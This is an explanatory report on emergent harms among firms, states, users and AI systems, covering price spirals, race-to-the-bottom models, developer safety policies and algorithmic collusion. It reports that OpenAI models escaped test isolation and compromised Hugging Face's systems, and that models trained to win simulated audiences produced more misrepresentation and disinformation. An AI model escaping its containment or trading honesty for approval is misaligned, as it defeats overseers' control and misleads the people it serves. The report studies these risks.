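# Emergent harms from the interacting objectives of firms, users, states and AI systems

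## How a harm can arise that nobody intends

An emergent harm is a harm that several actors produce together through separate choices, although none of them intended it and none could have produced it alone. Traffic jams and exhausted fishing grounds are familiar examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made such harms more important to study, because firms, states and private users now delegate pricing, purchasing, hiring and trading to software that reacts to other people's software, often with nobody watching. Economists, political scientists and AI safety researchers all study these problems but use different terms, so we define the main ones here using a small case in which every number is on record.

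### Two booksellers on Amazon

In April 2011 a researcher in a fruit-fly laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91. Michael Eisen, who headed the laboratory, describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how both prices kept rising in a fixed pattern. Once a day one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

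Eisen could only guess at the motives, but his guesses fit both numbers. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to price it just below every other new copy on the page. Bordeebook probably had no copy. It had a much longer record of good ratings, so it could list the book at a markup and buy one elsewhere if an order came in. Either rule is harmless against a rival that holds its price at $100, because profnath's program would settle at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06.

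The two programs could never settle on a price. One full round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so after *n* rounds a starting price *P* becomes *P* × 1.268ⁿ. Nobody recorded the price at which the spiral began. If bordeebook's copy started at $100, its price would pass $1,000 in the tenth round and $1 million in the thirty-ninth, and it would reach its peak of $23,698,655.93 after about 52 rounds, or seven and a half weeks at one round a day. The prices Eisen recorded fit this arithmetic closely. Eight rounds from bordeebook's $3,536,675.57 lead to within about $50 of the peak, which came on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, evidently because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, still 1.27059 times profnath's.

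An *actor* is anyone or anything whose choices affect the outcome. Here the actors are the two sellers, but elsewhere they may be users, states or AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as buying, posting or running code to complete a task for someone. An *objective* is what an actor is trying to achieve, or the quantity that an algorithm maximises. The sellers' objective was ordinary profit, while their programs maximised nothing and only applied a multiplier. Together the two rules formed a *feedback loop*, in which an effect returns to change its own cause. The *loop gain* is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each time round the loop. A disturbance grows if the gain is above one and dies out if it is below one. The gain here was 1.268. Any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17 per cent would have outweighed profnath's tiny discount and sent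 the price up without limit.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A laboratory that wanted a new copy at a normal price bore a trivial one, since nobody is known to have paid millions for the book. The case shows how such harms can arise but is little evidence of how large they can be. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls the mechanism accidental steering, in which several agents alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and the agent that fails could not have triggered the failure by itself.

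"Emergent" has other uses in AI research. In work on language models, it often describes an ability that large models have and smaller ones lack. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) also applies the word to behaviour that arises when a single agent is coupled to tools and memory, which it distinguishes from behaviour that arises among many agents. In this report, an emergent harm always involves more than one actor.

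### When both sides lose and neither gains by changing

The price spiral was unstable, and either seller could have gained by ending it. Other emergent harms persist because they result from a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing its own choice alone. This is called a *Nash equilibrium* in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others.

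In this invented example, two sellers in the same marketplace each earn $10 a day, and each can pay a person $3 a day to check its automated prices. Each seller that checks makes shoppers trust the whole marketplace a little more, which brings both sellers an extra $2 a day. Their daily earnings are as follows.

| | Seller B checks | Seller B does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A checks | A earns $11, B earns $11 | A earns $9, B earns $12 |
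| Seller A does not check | A earns $12, B earns $9 | A earns $10, B earns $10 |

If B checks, A earns $11 by checking and $12 by not checking. If B does not check, A earns $9 by checking and $10 by not checking. Either way, A earns a dollar more by leaving its prices unchecked, and the same is true for B. So neither checks, and each earns $10, although each would earn $11 if both checked. The cause is an externality, not a miscalculation. A seller who checks pays the full $3 but keeps only half of the $4 that the checking creates. If A checks anyway, out of conscience, its earnings fall to $9, and B, now earning $12, still has no reason to check. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

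Unstable loops and bad equilibria need different kinds of analysis. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that when systems keep adapting to one another, a search for undesirable equilibria will miss much of what can go wrong, including runaway loops, endless cycles and chaos.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Writers on AI policy long divided the risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and on one agent, a malicious user or a careless engineer, whose better conduct would have made the harm much less likely. They argued that in many situations the risk would stay roughly the same even if one agent changed its behaviour. This is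 *structural risk*, which comes from the incentives and relations among actors. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Their historical example is the European railway system before 1914. Its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped start and widen a war that grew largely out of defensive moves. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as designed and no one misused them, so their part in the war fits neither of the usual categories, accident and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw a possible parallel in nuclear strategy. If AI made missiles and submarines easier to track, a state might doubt that it could retaliate after an attack, and might escalate early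 in a crisis even if its aims were purely defensive. The fighting might not involve AI. They left open how plausible this scenario was.

Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like a plain accident. After the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but that engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. Commentators had initially blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car compare badly with competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

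The boundaries are therefore loose, and negligence is hard to classify. Commenters on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("x-risk" means existential risk), placed negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and misuse. One of them, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, added that people do assign blame for accidents, as they did to Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That connotation can mislead, because competition helps explain why Uber's engineers disabled a brake but does not excuse them.

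### Misalignment of a single system

Misalignment is a further category, which concerns AI systems whose behaviour or goals depart from what people intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the word only when a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If the system causes the harm unknowingly, the paper calls it a mistake. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from the dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.

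By that strict standard the bookseller spiral does not qualify, because a price cap in one program would have stopped it. Emergent harm is a broader category, which requires only that no actor could have caused the harm alone, whether or not one could have prevented it. Whether one actor could prevent a harm can also depend on scale. Eisen thought it impossible that he had found the only example, because any two sellers whose pricing factors multiply to more than one will produce the same spiral. A single seller can fix its own listing and leave the marketplace as exposed as before. Similarly, Shah and colleagues put structural risks outside the scope of their paper because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to provide.

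Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that an aligned AI system can still contribute to harm through effects outside the model. A misaligned system may also happen to do no harm. If every bad outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, the claim that a system is misaligned can no longer be tested. He also argues that alignment does not generally compose, so a group of aligned systems may still cause harm collectively. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same point about systems built entirely from compliant components.

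Some experimental evidence supports the idea that groups have properties their members lack. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) describes a study in which he and his colleagues had language-model agents play a naming game that rewarded them for choosing the same name as their partner. The agents favoured no particular name when tested one at a time, but the group could develop a strong preference for one. This bias was harmless, but testing each agent separately would not have revealed it.

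### Who is accountable

Zwetsloot and Dafoe sort risks by what would have to change. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) instead sorts society-wide harms by who is accountable for the technology. Its taxonomy is a decision tree, in which the first question answered "no" gives the type of harm.

| Question about the creators of the AI technology | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for it? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
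| Did they expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation (if yes, Type 6: state weaponisation) |

Critch and Russell illustrate Type 1 with the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted, and with an invented story. In the story, scientists release a free algorithm that predicts things about people from public data. Employers use it to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to direct their investigations, so they arrest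 more of the unemployed. News of these arrests enters the data and makes the next predictions worse. The employers, the police and the algorithm together produce the harm, which grows with each cycle.

The tree covers every case by construction, but Critch and Russell admit that this doesn't prove it useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would be exhaustive too. Its value lies in including Type 1, because most earlier technical work on society-wide risks had assumed a single misaligned system. Type 1 is not the same as emergent harm, however, because the tree classifies harms by the creators' position and expectations rather than by how the harm comes about. In another of their examples, a chatbot persuades someone to spend a pleasant lunch break in Central Park, but when a million copies persuade a million people, the park becomes unbearable. Because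 one company made the bot, the tree would probably classify this harm as Type 2, not Type 1. The harm is still emergent, since no single user or copy of the bot could have spoiled the park.

### Three kinds of failure and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, consider only groups of advanced AI agents and classify failures by the agents' objectives. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. It covers any outcome that could be made better for some agents without making it worse for the others, so the two sellers who leave their prices unchecked are in conflict even without a dispute. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, as when pricing algorithms learn to hold prices above the competitive level. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: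 information asymmetries (some agents know what others do not), network effects (small changes in the agents or their connections transform the behaviour of the whole group), selection pressures (training and competition favour undesirable traits), destabilising dynamics (agents that adapt to one another create runaway feedback loops), problems of commitment and trust (agents cannot make believable promises), emergent agency (a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack) and multi-agent security (many interacting agents create new ways to attack). The last factor includes deliberate attacks, so the taxonomy also covers some intended harms.

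The same paper reports an experiment on miscoordination. One copy of GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. A third model described road scenes to both. Although each model had learned its rule correctly, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. The experimenters chose rules that conflict, so the result shows that such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how often they will happen. According to the paper, miscoordination is expected to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. The outlook is less hopeful for conflict and collusion, where the agents' own objectives work against the desired result and greater ability may make matters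 worse. When the taxonomy appeared in February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* acknowledged that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged.

### A test for emergent harm

Emergent harm differs from related kinds of harm because it would remain even if every actor were well-meaning and every system worked as specified. The harms from the railway timetables, the crowded park and the price spiral all meet this condition. Harm from a phishing campaign does not, because it depends on malice. Harm from a self-driving car that misreads the road would disappear if the car's perception worked, and harm from an AI system that deceives its developers would disappear if the system did what they intended.

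"Well-meaning" here means wishing nobody harm while pursuing an ordinary objective such as profit or security. If it meant giving everyone's interests equal weight, both sellers in the table would check their prices, because $3 of cost yields $4 of benefit, and there would be no dilemma. Equal weight would not have prevented the price spiral, however, because neither seller gained from it. They lacked a cap on the price or a person paying attention to it.

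Bordeebook's multiplier works well against a seller with a fixed price and becomes a fault only in combination with profnath's. A sceptic could still say that perhaps one of the programs was badly specified and the whole affair was an accident. This objection has some merit, because Eisen himself remarked that the programs had no built-in sanity check, and a cap would have been prudent. The Uber crash is harder to classify, because a working brake would probably have prevented it, but the pressure that led engineers to disable the brake would still have existed.

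## How competition rewards conduct that competitors would rather avoid

Uber's engineers switched off a brake partly because they feared comparison with rival cars. Pressure of this kind can change a whole industry through a process called competitive selection. One firm adopts a practice that cuts its costs or wins customers, while much of the harm falls on other people. It takes market share from its rivals, who must then copy the practice or shrink. As more of them copy it, the few that hold out fall further behind, until the practice is universal and no longer gives any firm an advantage. The firms may all have preferred things as they were, but any firm that went back alone would fall behind.

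Selection can change what firms do or which firms exist, at very different speeds. Suppose there are ten firms of equal size, and one adopts a practice that makes its sales grow by 10 per cent a year while the others' sales stay flat. If nobody copies it, the firm needs about 23 years to reach half the market and about 46 to reach nine-tenths. If the others copy it, the change can be complete in months. Firms that copied reluctantly would probably welcome a rule that stopped everyone from using the practice. If the reluctant firms have disappeared, as human-run companies do in Andrew Critch's story of a "Production Web", the survivors may not want to stop and may lobby against the rule. In practice, firms often change their behaviour because they fear being replaced, long before any firm fails.

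Selection also happens inside a single firm. A company that tests a hundred advertisements and keeps the one that sells best will end up with a deceptive one if deception sells best, even if no employee decided to deceive customers.

### A model of a race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure among teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who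 wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both take complete precautions, there is no disaster, and each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 0.595. It avoids disaster in nine out of ten of those wins, so its expected value rises to about 0.54. The best reply to a fully cautious rival is a safety level of about 0.82. The best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, the best reply to that is about 0.62, and the replies keep falling towards 0.5. At 0.5, neither team gains by changing its safety level alone. If one team cut its level to 0.4, its expected value would fall from 0.25 to 0.238, and if it raised its level to 0.6, its expected value would fall to 0.243. In this Nash equilibrium, the chance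 of disaster is 50 per cent, and each team's expected value is half what it would be if both took complete precautions.

To derive the general formula, suppose a team cuts safety by a small amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of disaster of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). Extra teams increase the danger because each team wins less often and so has less to lose by being reckless. If μ is at least *en*, skill matters so much more than cutting corners that every team takes full precautions.

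When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams cut corners most, to make up for their weakness. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest always wins, but its safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. If it were more cautious, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to risk disaster by cutting corners to overtake it. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is 0.2 ahead therefore runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

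| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when skill largely decides who wins and each team knows only its own capability. Going from two teams to five can then lower the risk (from 3 to 1.3 per cent at μ = 5 and enmity 0.5), because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers now publish test scores with each release, so the industry has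 probably moved away from ignorance, towards the right-hand columns.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions that there is one prize and no second place, that the teams cannot make binding agreements, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, a reader objected to the last assumption because teams may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. If so, precautions slow teams down less than the model assumes. The result depends even more on *e*, the teams' enmity. A team that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.1, and two such teams would take complete precautions at any μ above 0.2. Real teams could hold that view and still race if they underestimated the risk, but the model excludes this possibility by assuming that they know the risk. The model shows that rational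 teams can race towards an outcome that all of them dislike, but it provides no evidence about how strongly real developers feel the pressure to race.

### Training language models to win approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether selecting language models for success makes them less honest. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, in which the god Moloch stands for competition that ruins everyone who takes part. El and Zou gave three tasks to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to this source material. Each task had 1,024 training items and another 1,024 test items.

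The audience consisted of 20 characters played by another model, GPT-4o-mini. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one. El and Zou used these responses to train the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they kept only the message that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to produce more like it. In *text feedback*, they also trained the model to predict what the audience members had thought of both messages.

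They then matched each trained model against its untrained version and had GPT-4o check the messages for five kinds of bad conduct. In the table, a win rate of 50 per cent means no gain over the untrained version. The other figures are the percentages of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection | Llama, text feedback |
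|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** win rate | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| **Elections:** win rate | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Populist language | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| **Social media:** win rate | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
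| Disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Bad conduct increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter under text feedback even though the model won more often. Typical lapses were small. One trained model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

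The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's 6.3-point gain in sales came with a 5.7 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and the 14.0 per cent rise came with a 5.9-point gain in sales. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media figures do come from the same model and training method. Qwen with text feedback gained 7.5 points while its disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. Large relative increases can also reflect small counts. Qwen's 57 per cent rise in misrepresentation means roughly 15 flagged pitches in 1,024 instead of 9. Its sales barely rose, so the added dishonesty can hardly have been necessary for success and may be a side effect of the training.

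The measures are also rough. The disinformation check flags any number that is missing from the source, even a true one, and the populism check looks for phrases such as "fight for the people", which many voters would not consider harmful. When El and Zou repeated the whole study with an audience defined by age, sex, education, residence and income instead of by biographies, the gains in success remained. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by 18 and 19 per cent on average. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

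Researchers can use a simulated audience to test cheaply, over thousands of messages, how a model changes when it is rewarded only for winning approval, but real people might not reward the same messages. El and Zou checked this only in the sales task, where 38 people compared product descriptions from Llama before and after text feedback. Participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated result. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent although each person made about 25, so it overstates the certainty somewhat. The comparison also did not establish that people preferred the deceptive pitches in particular. Simulated shoppers never receive the product, so they cannot discover that a watch case described as silicone is made of something else and return it. The experiment therefore measures the push towards dishonesty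 in the absence of returns, bad reviews, lawsuits and fact-checkers, which might counter it.

### Pause commitments

AI developers have described their own position in terms close to the race model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

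Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to the second list alone. It gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. The total risk depends on all developers, so if one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its capability thresholds had proved hard to judge, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. In other statements it emphasized competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*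 reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

No rival had displaced Anthropic, and the company acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It changed its behaviour because it expected to lose its place otherwise. Its argument also goes beyond the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team that withdraws makes the race safer. At full enmity and with no information, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 75 per cent, because the remaining teams are under less pressure. A pause by one developer can raise the total risk only if that developer is more careful than the rest, and the model assumes that all teams have the same motives. Anthropic may well be more careful, but any developer that believes this of itself can make the same argument, and if they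 all do, none of them will pause.

The new policy still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. The policy does not require it to wait when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the race model predicts the most danger. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but competitors cannot rely on it to do so.

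The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Some of them now regard all safety commitments by AI companies as worthless. One company's commitment to pause could give others a reason to make their own, but they have less reason to do so if the developer best known for such a promise gives it up.

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, includes a similar consideration. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, it could adjust the safeguards it requires. It could do so only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's,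 and shares information to back up that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line "we may adjust our requirements" from OpenAI's announcement, where the conditions follow that line.

Two developers that both obeyed this clause could not drag each other's safeguards down, since each would have to keep its own stronger than the other's. A third developer without such a rule could still pull both down to just above its own level. The test of overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a reckless system is in use, each further relaxation adds little to the danger. Ten companies could each truthfully conclude that their own change made no meaningful difference, even if the ten changes together increased the risk a lot.

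OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, although its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still linked to the 2025 version. The reason for the rewrite is evidence against a simple account of racing. During internal tests, OpenAI's models had broken out of their isolation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found that a coming model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" level of cyber-attack ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and made closer monitoring mandatory for its most capable models, which required roughly 20 per cent more computing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

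So a leading developer can slow down alone, at least for a time and after a scare, but OpenAI does not appear to think this can last. On 30 November 2026 it proposed shared standards under which developers would have to show their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause had hurt it competitively and that a company holding back alone can fall behind.

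### The United States and China

Governments face a version of the same choice. If the United States slows its developers and China does not, the United States risks a Chinese lead in cyber-attack, intelligence or weapons. China faces the same risk if it slows down alone. Both might prefer a slower pace for everyone, but no authority can bind them both in the way the US government can bind two American companies. Competition seldom eliminates states as it does firms, so the pressure works by changing their policies, much as it does when states loosen their rules to attract firms.

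OpenAI treats competition between states as normal. Altman and Brockman, two of its founders, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Anthropic observes that policy has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety has gained little ground at the federal level in the United States. Rivalry between states could explain this shift, but so could domestic politics. Developers also benefit when the fear of falling behind discourages regulation, so their statements are weak evidence of how hard governments are competing.

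In the model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. Measures that hold back a rival, such as the limits the United States placed on advanced chip exports to China in 2022, may lengthen the lead and let the leader be more cautious. But they may also increase the enmity, and if both doubled, the leader would be no safer than before. Armstrong and colleagues preferred to reduce enmity directly by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

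### When competition raises standards

Competition can also encourage safer conduct. Anthropic hoped that its first policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look safer, and by its own assessment this partly worked. Within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added filters against help with biological weapons, as Anthropic had. Laws in California, New York and the European Union later required such frameworks from leading developers. Other companies might have acted without Anthropic's example, but a pure race to the bottom would not predict these steps. The steps were also fairly inexpensive. Anthropic says it could apply its present safeguards alone "at reasonable costs", and it withdrew its commitment before reaching the levels where costs would be much higher.

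Whether the two sellers check their automated prices depends on what they gain by checking and what they lose by not checking. Checking would cost each of them $3 a day and bring it only $2, so neither does it. If shoppers could see which seller checked and bought from that one, checking might bring it $3.50 a day instead, and it would then check whatever its rival did. Reputation and customers' demand for reliability both work in this way. Liability instead makes it more expensive not to check. A seller that doesn't check is $1 a day better off, so a daily 1 per cent chance of a $150 penalty, which costs $1.50 a day on average, makes checking the better choice. A $50 penalty would be too small, because it would cost only $0.50 a day on average.

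Competition raises standards when a firm gains enough from its own care or loses enough from its own carelessness. Whether this happens depends on the kind of harm. A business that uses an AI model to write software soon notices if the code fails, and can change supplier. But it has no way to notice whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon, and may find the safeguard a nuisance when it blocks a harmless request. Competition can therefore make models both more reliable and more dangerous. Liability is also weakest against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Reputation may not help either, because it depends on failures that people can see and compare, and there may be none before a catastrophe.

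The same reasoning applies to the three tasks in *Moloch's Bargain*, which cover sales, elections and social media. A buyer can return a watch case, and American law already prohibits deceptive selling. Voters who believe an invented statistic have no similar remedy and may never learn that it was false. During the experiments, OpenAI's service refused to train a model on election material but accepted the other two tasks, so in this case the supplier imposed a restraint where the market was least able to correct itself.

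The Hugging Face breach is also consistent with developers paying for safeguards against harms they bear themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as another company's systems. OpenAI publicly suffered part of the damage, and it paid for more monitoring. It has much less reason to spend a fifth more on computing for a safeguard that protects only outsiders from a rare disaster.

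Where customers and courts cannot give firms an incentive to be careful, each firm can still promise to be careful if its competitors are, as Anthropic does in its remaining commitments. A firm that makes this promise loses little if the others refuse, and is not tempted to defect if they agree. But the promise works only if each firm can check what precautions the others are taking. That is harder to find out than their capabilities, which were all that teams learned about one another in the race model, where this knowledge increased the danger. Anthropic warns that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether its competitors have met the condition, and will have to use its judgement.

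## How separate pricing algorithms raise prices

Competition normally pushes prices down, because a seller that charges too much loses customers to a cheaper rival. But sellers whose software sets prices separately, each for its own profit, can settle at a *supracompetitive price*, one above the Nash equilibrium price. Economists call this algorithmic collusion when the software learns to do this without anyone designing it to. The two booksellers' programs reached a price so absurd that somebody soon noticed, but programs that try to maximise profit may overcharge by only 10 or 20 per cent, which is much harder to see.

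### A demand curve that leaves out the rival

In the simplest case, separate pricing algorithms can raise prices without any strategy. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) study firms that use their own past prices and sales to estimate how demand responds to price, then charge whatever looks most profitable (*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*). The firms ignore their competitors' prices, as many real firms do because those prices are hard to observe or a simpler model is easier to fit.

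Suppose two firms sell similar products and have no costs. Each day, each firm sells

Q = 12 − 3 × (own price) + 1 × (rival's price).

A firm sells three fewer units when it raises its price by $1, and one more when its rival does. If the rival charges *r*, a firm that charges *p* earns *p*(12 − 3*p* + *r*), which is highest at *p* = (12 + *r*)/6. Each firm's price is the best reply to the other's when *p* = (12 + *p*)/6, so the Nash price is 12/5, or $2.40, and each firm earns $17.28 a day. A single owner of both firms would move the two prices together, so each product would sell 12 − 2*p* units. The owner would charge $3.00 and earn $18.00 from each. Two separate firms that understood their market would find it hard to keep charging $3.00, because either could cut its price to $2.50 and earn $18.75, leaving the other with $16.50.

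Suppose each firm fits a straight line to its own records of price and sales. If the rival's price has varied independently of its own, the firm finds the correct slope of −3. But if the two prices have risen and fallen together, every $1 increase in the firm's price came with a $1 increase in the rival's. The firm lost three sales through its own increase and gained one through the rival's, so its records show a net loss of two. It therefore fits the line Q = 12 − 2*p*, the single owner's demand curve, and charges $3.00. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. As long as both prices keep moving together, the firm's sales forecasts are correct, so it has no reason to suspect a mistake.

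Prices also rise when the two firms' prices move only partly together. If the rival's price rises on average by ρ dollars for each dollar increase in the firm's own price, the firm estimates a demand slope of −(3 − ρ), and both firms settle at a price of 12/(5 − ρ). This price is $2.40 when ρ is 0, about $2.67 when ρ is 0.5 and $3.00 when ρ is 1.

### How independent prices start to move together

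Earlier work on this mechanism had to assume some link between the firms, such as synchronized experiments. Baek and colleagues show that the link can develop by itself. In their model, each firm first tries random prices around some average, independently of the others. It then fits its line, charges the best price according to that line, adds the result to its records and repeats these steps.

Suppose both firms start with prices around $2.00. Their early prices are unrelated, so each firm estimates the slope of demand correctly and raises its price to its best reply, (12 + 2)/6, or $2.33. Because both prices rise together, demand now looks less sensitive to price in both firms' records than it is, so both raise their prices again. If they start around $3.50, both cut to about $2.58, and the shared fall creates the same bias.

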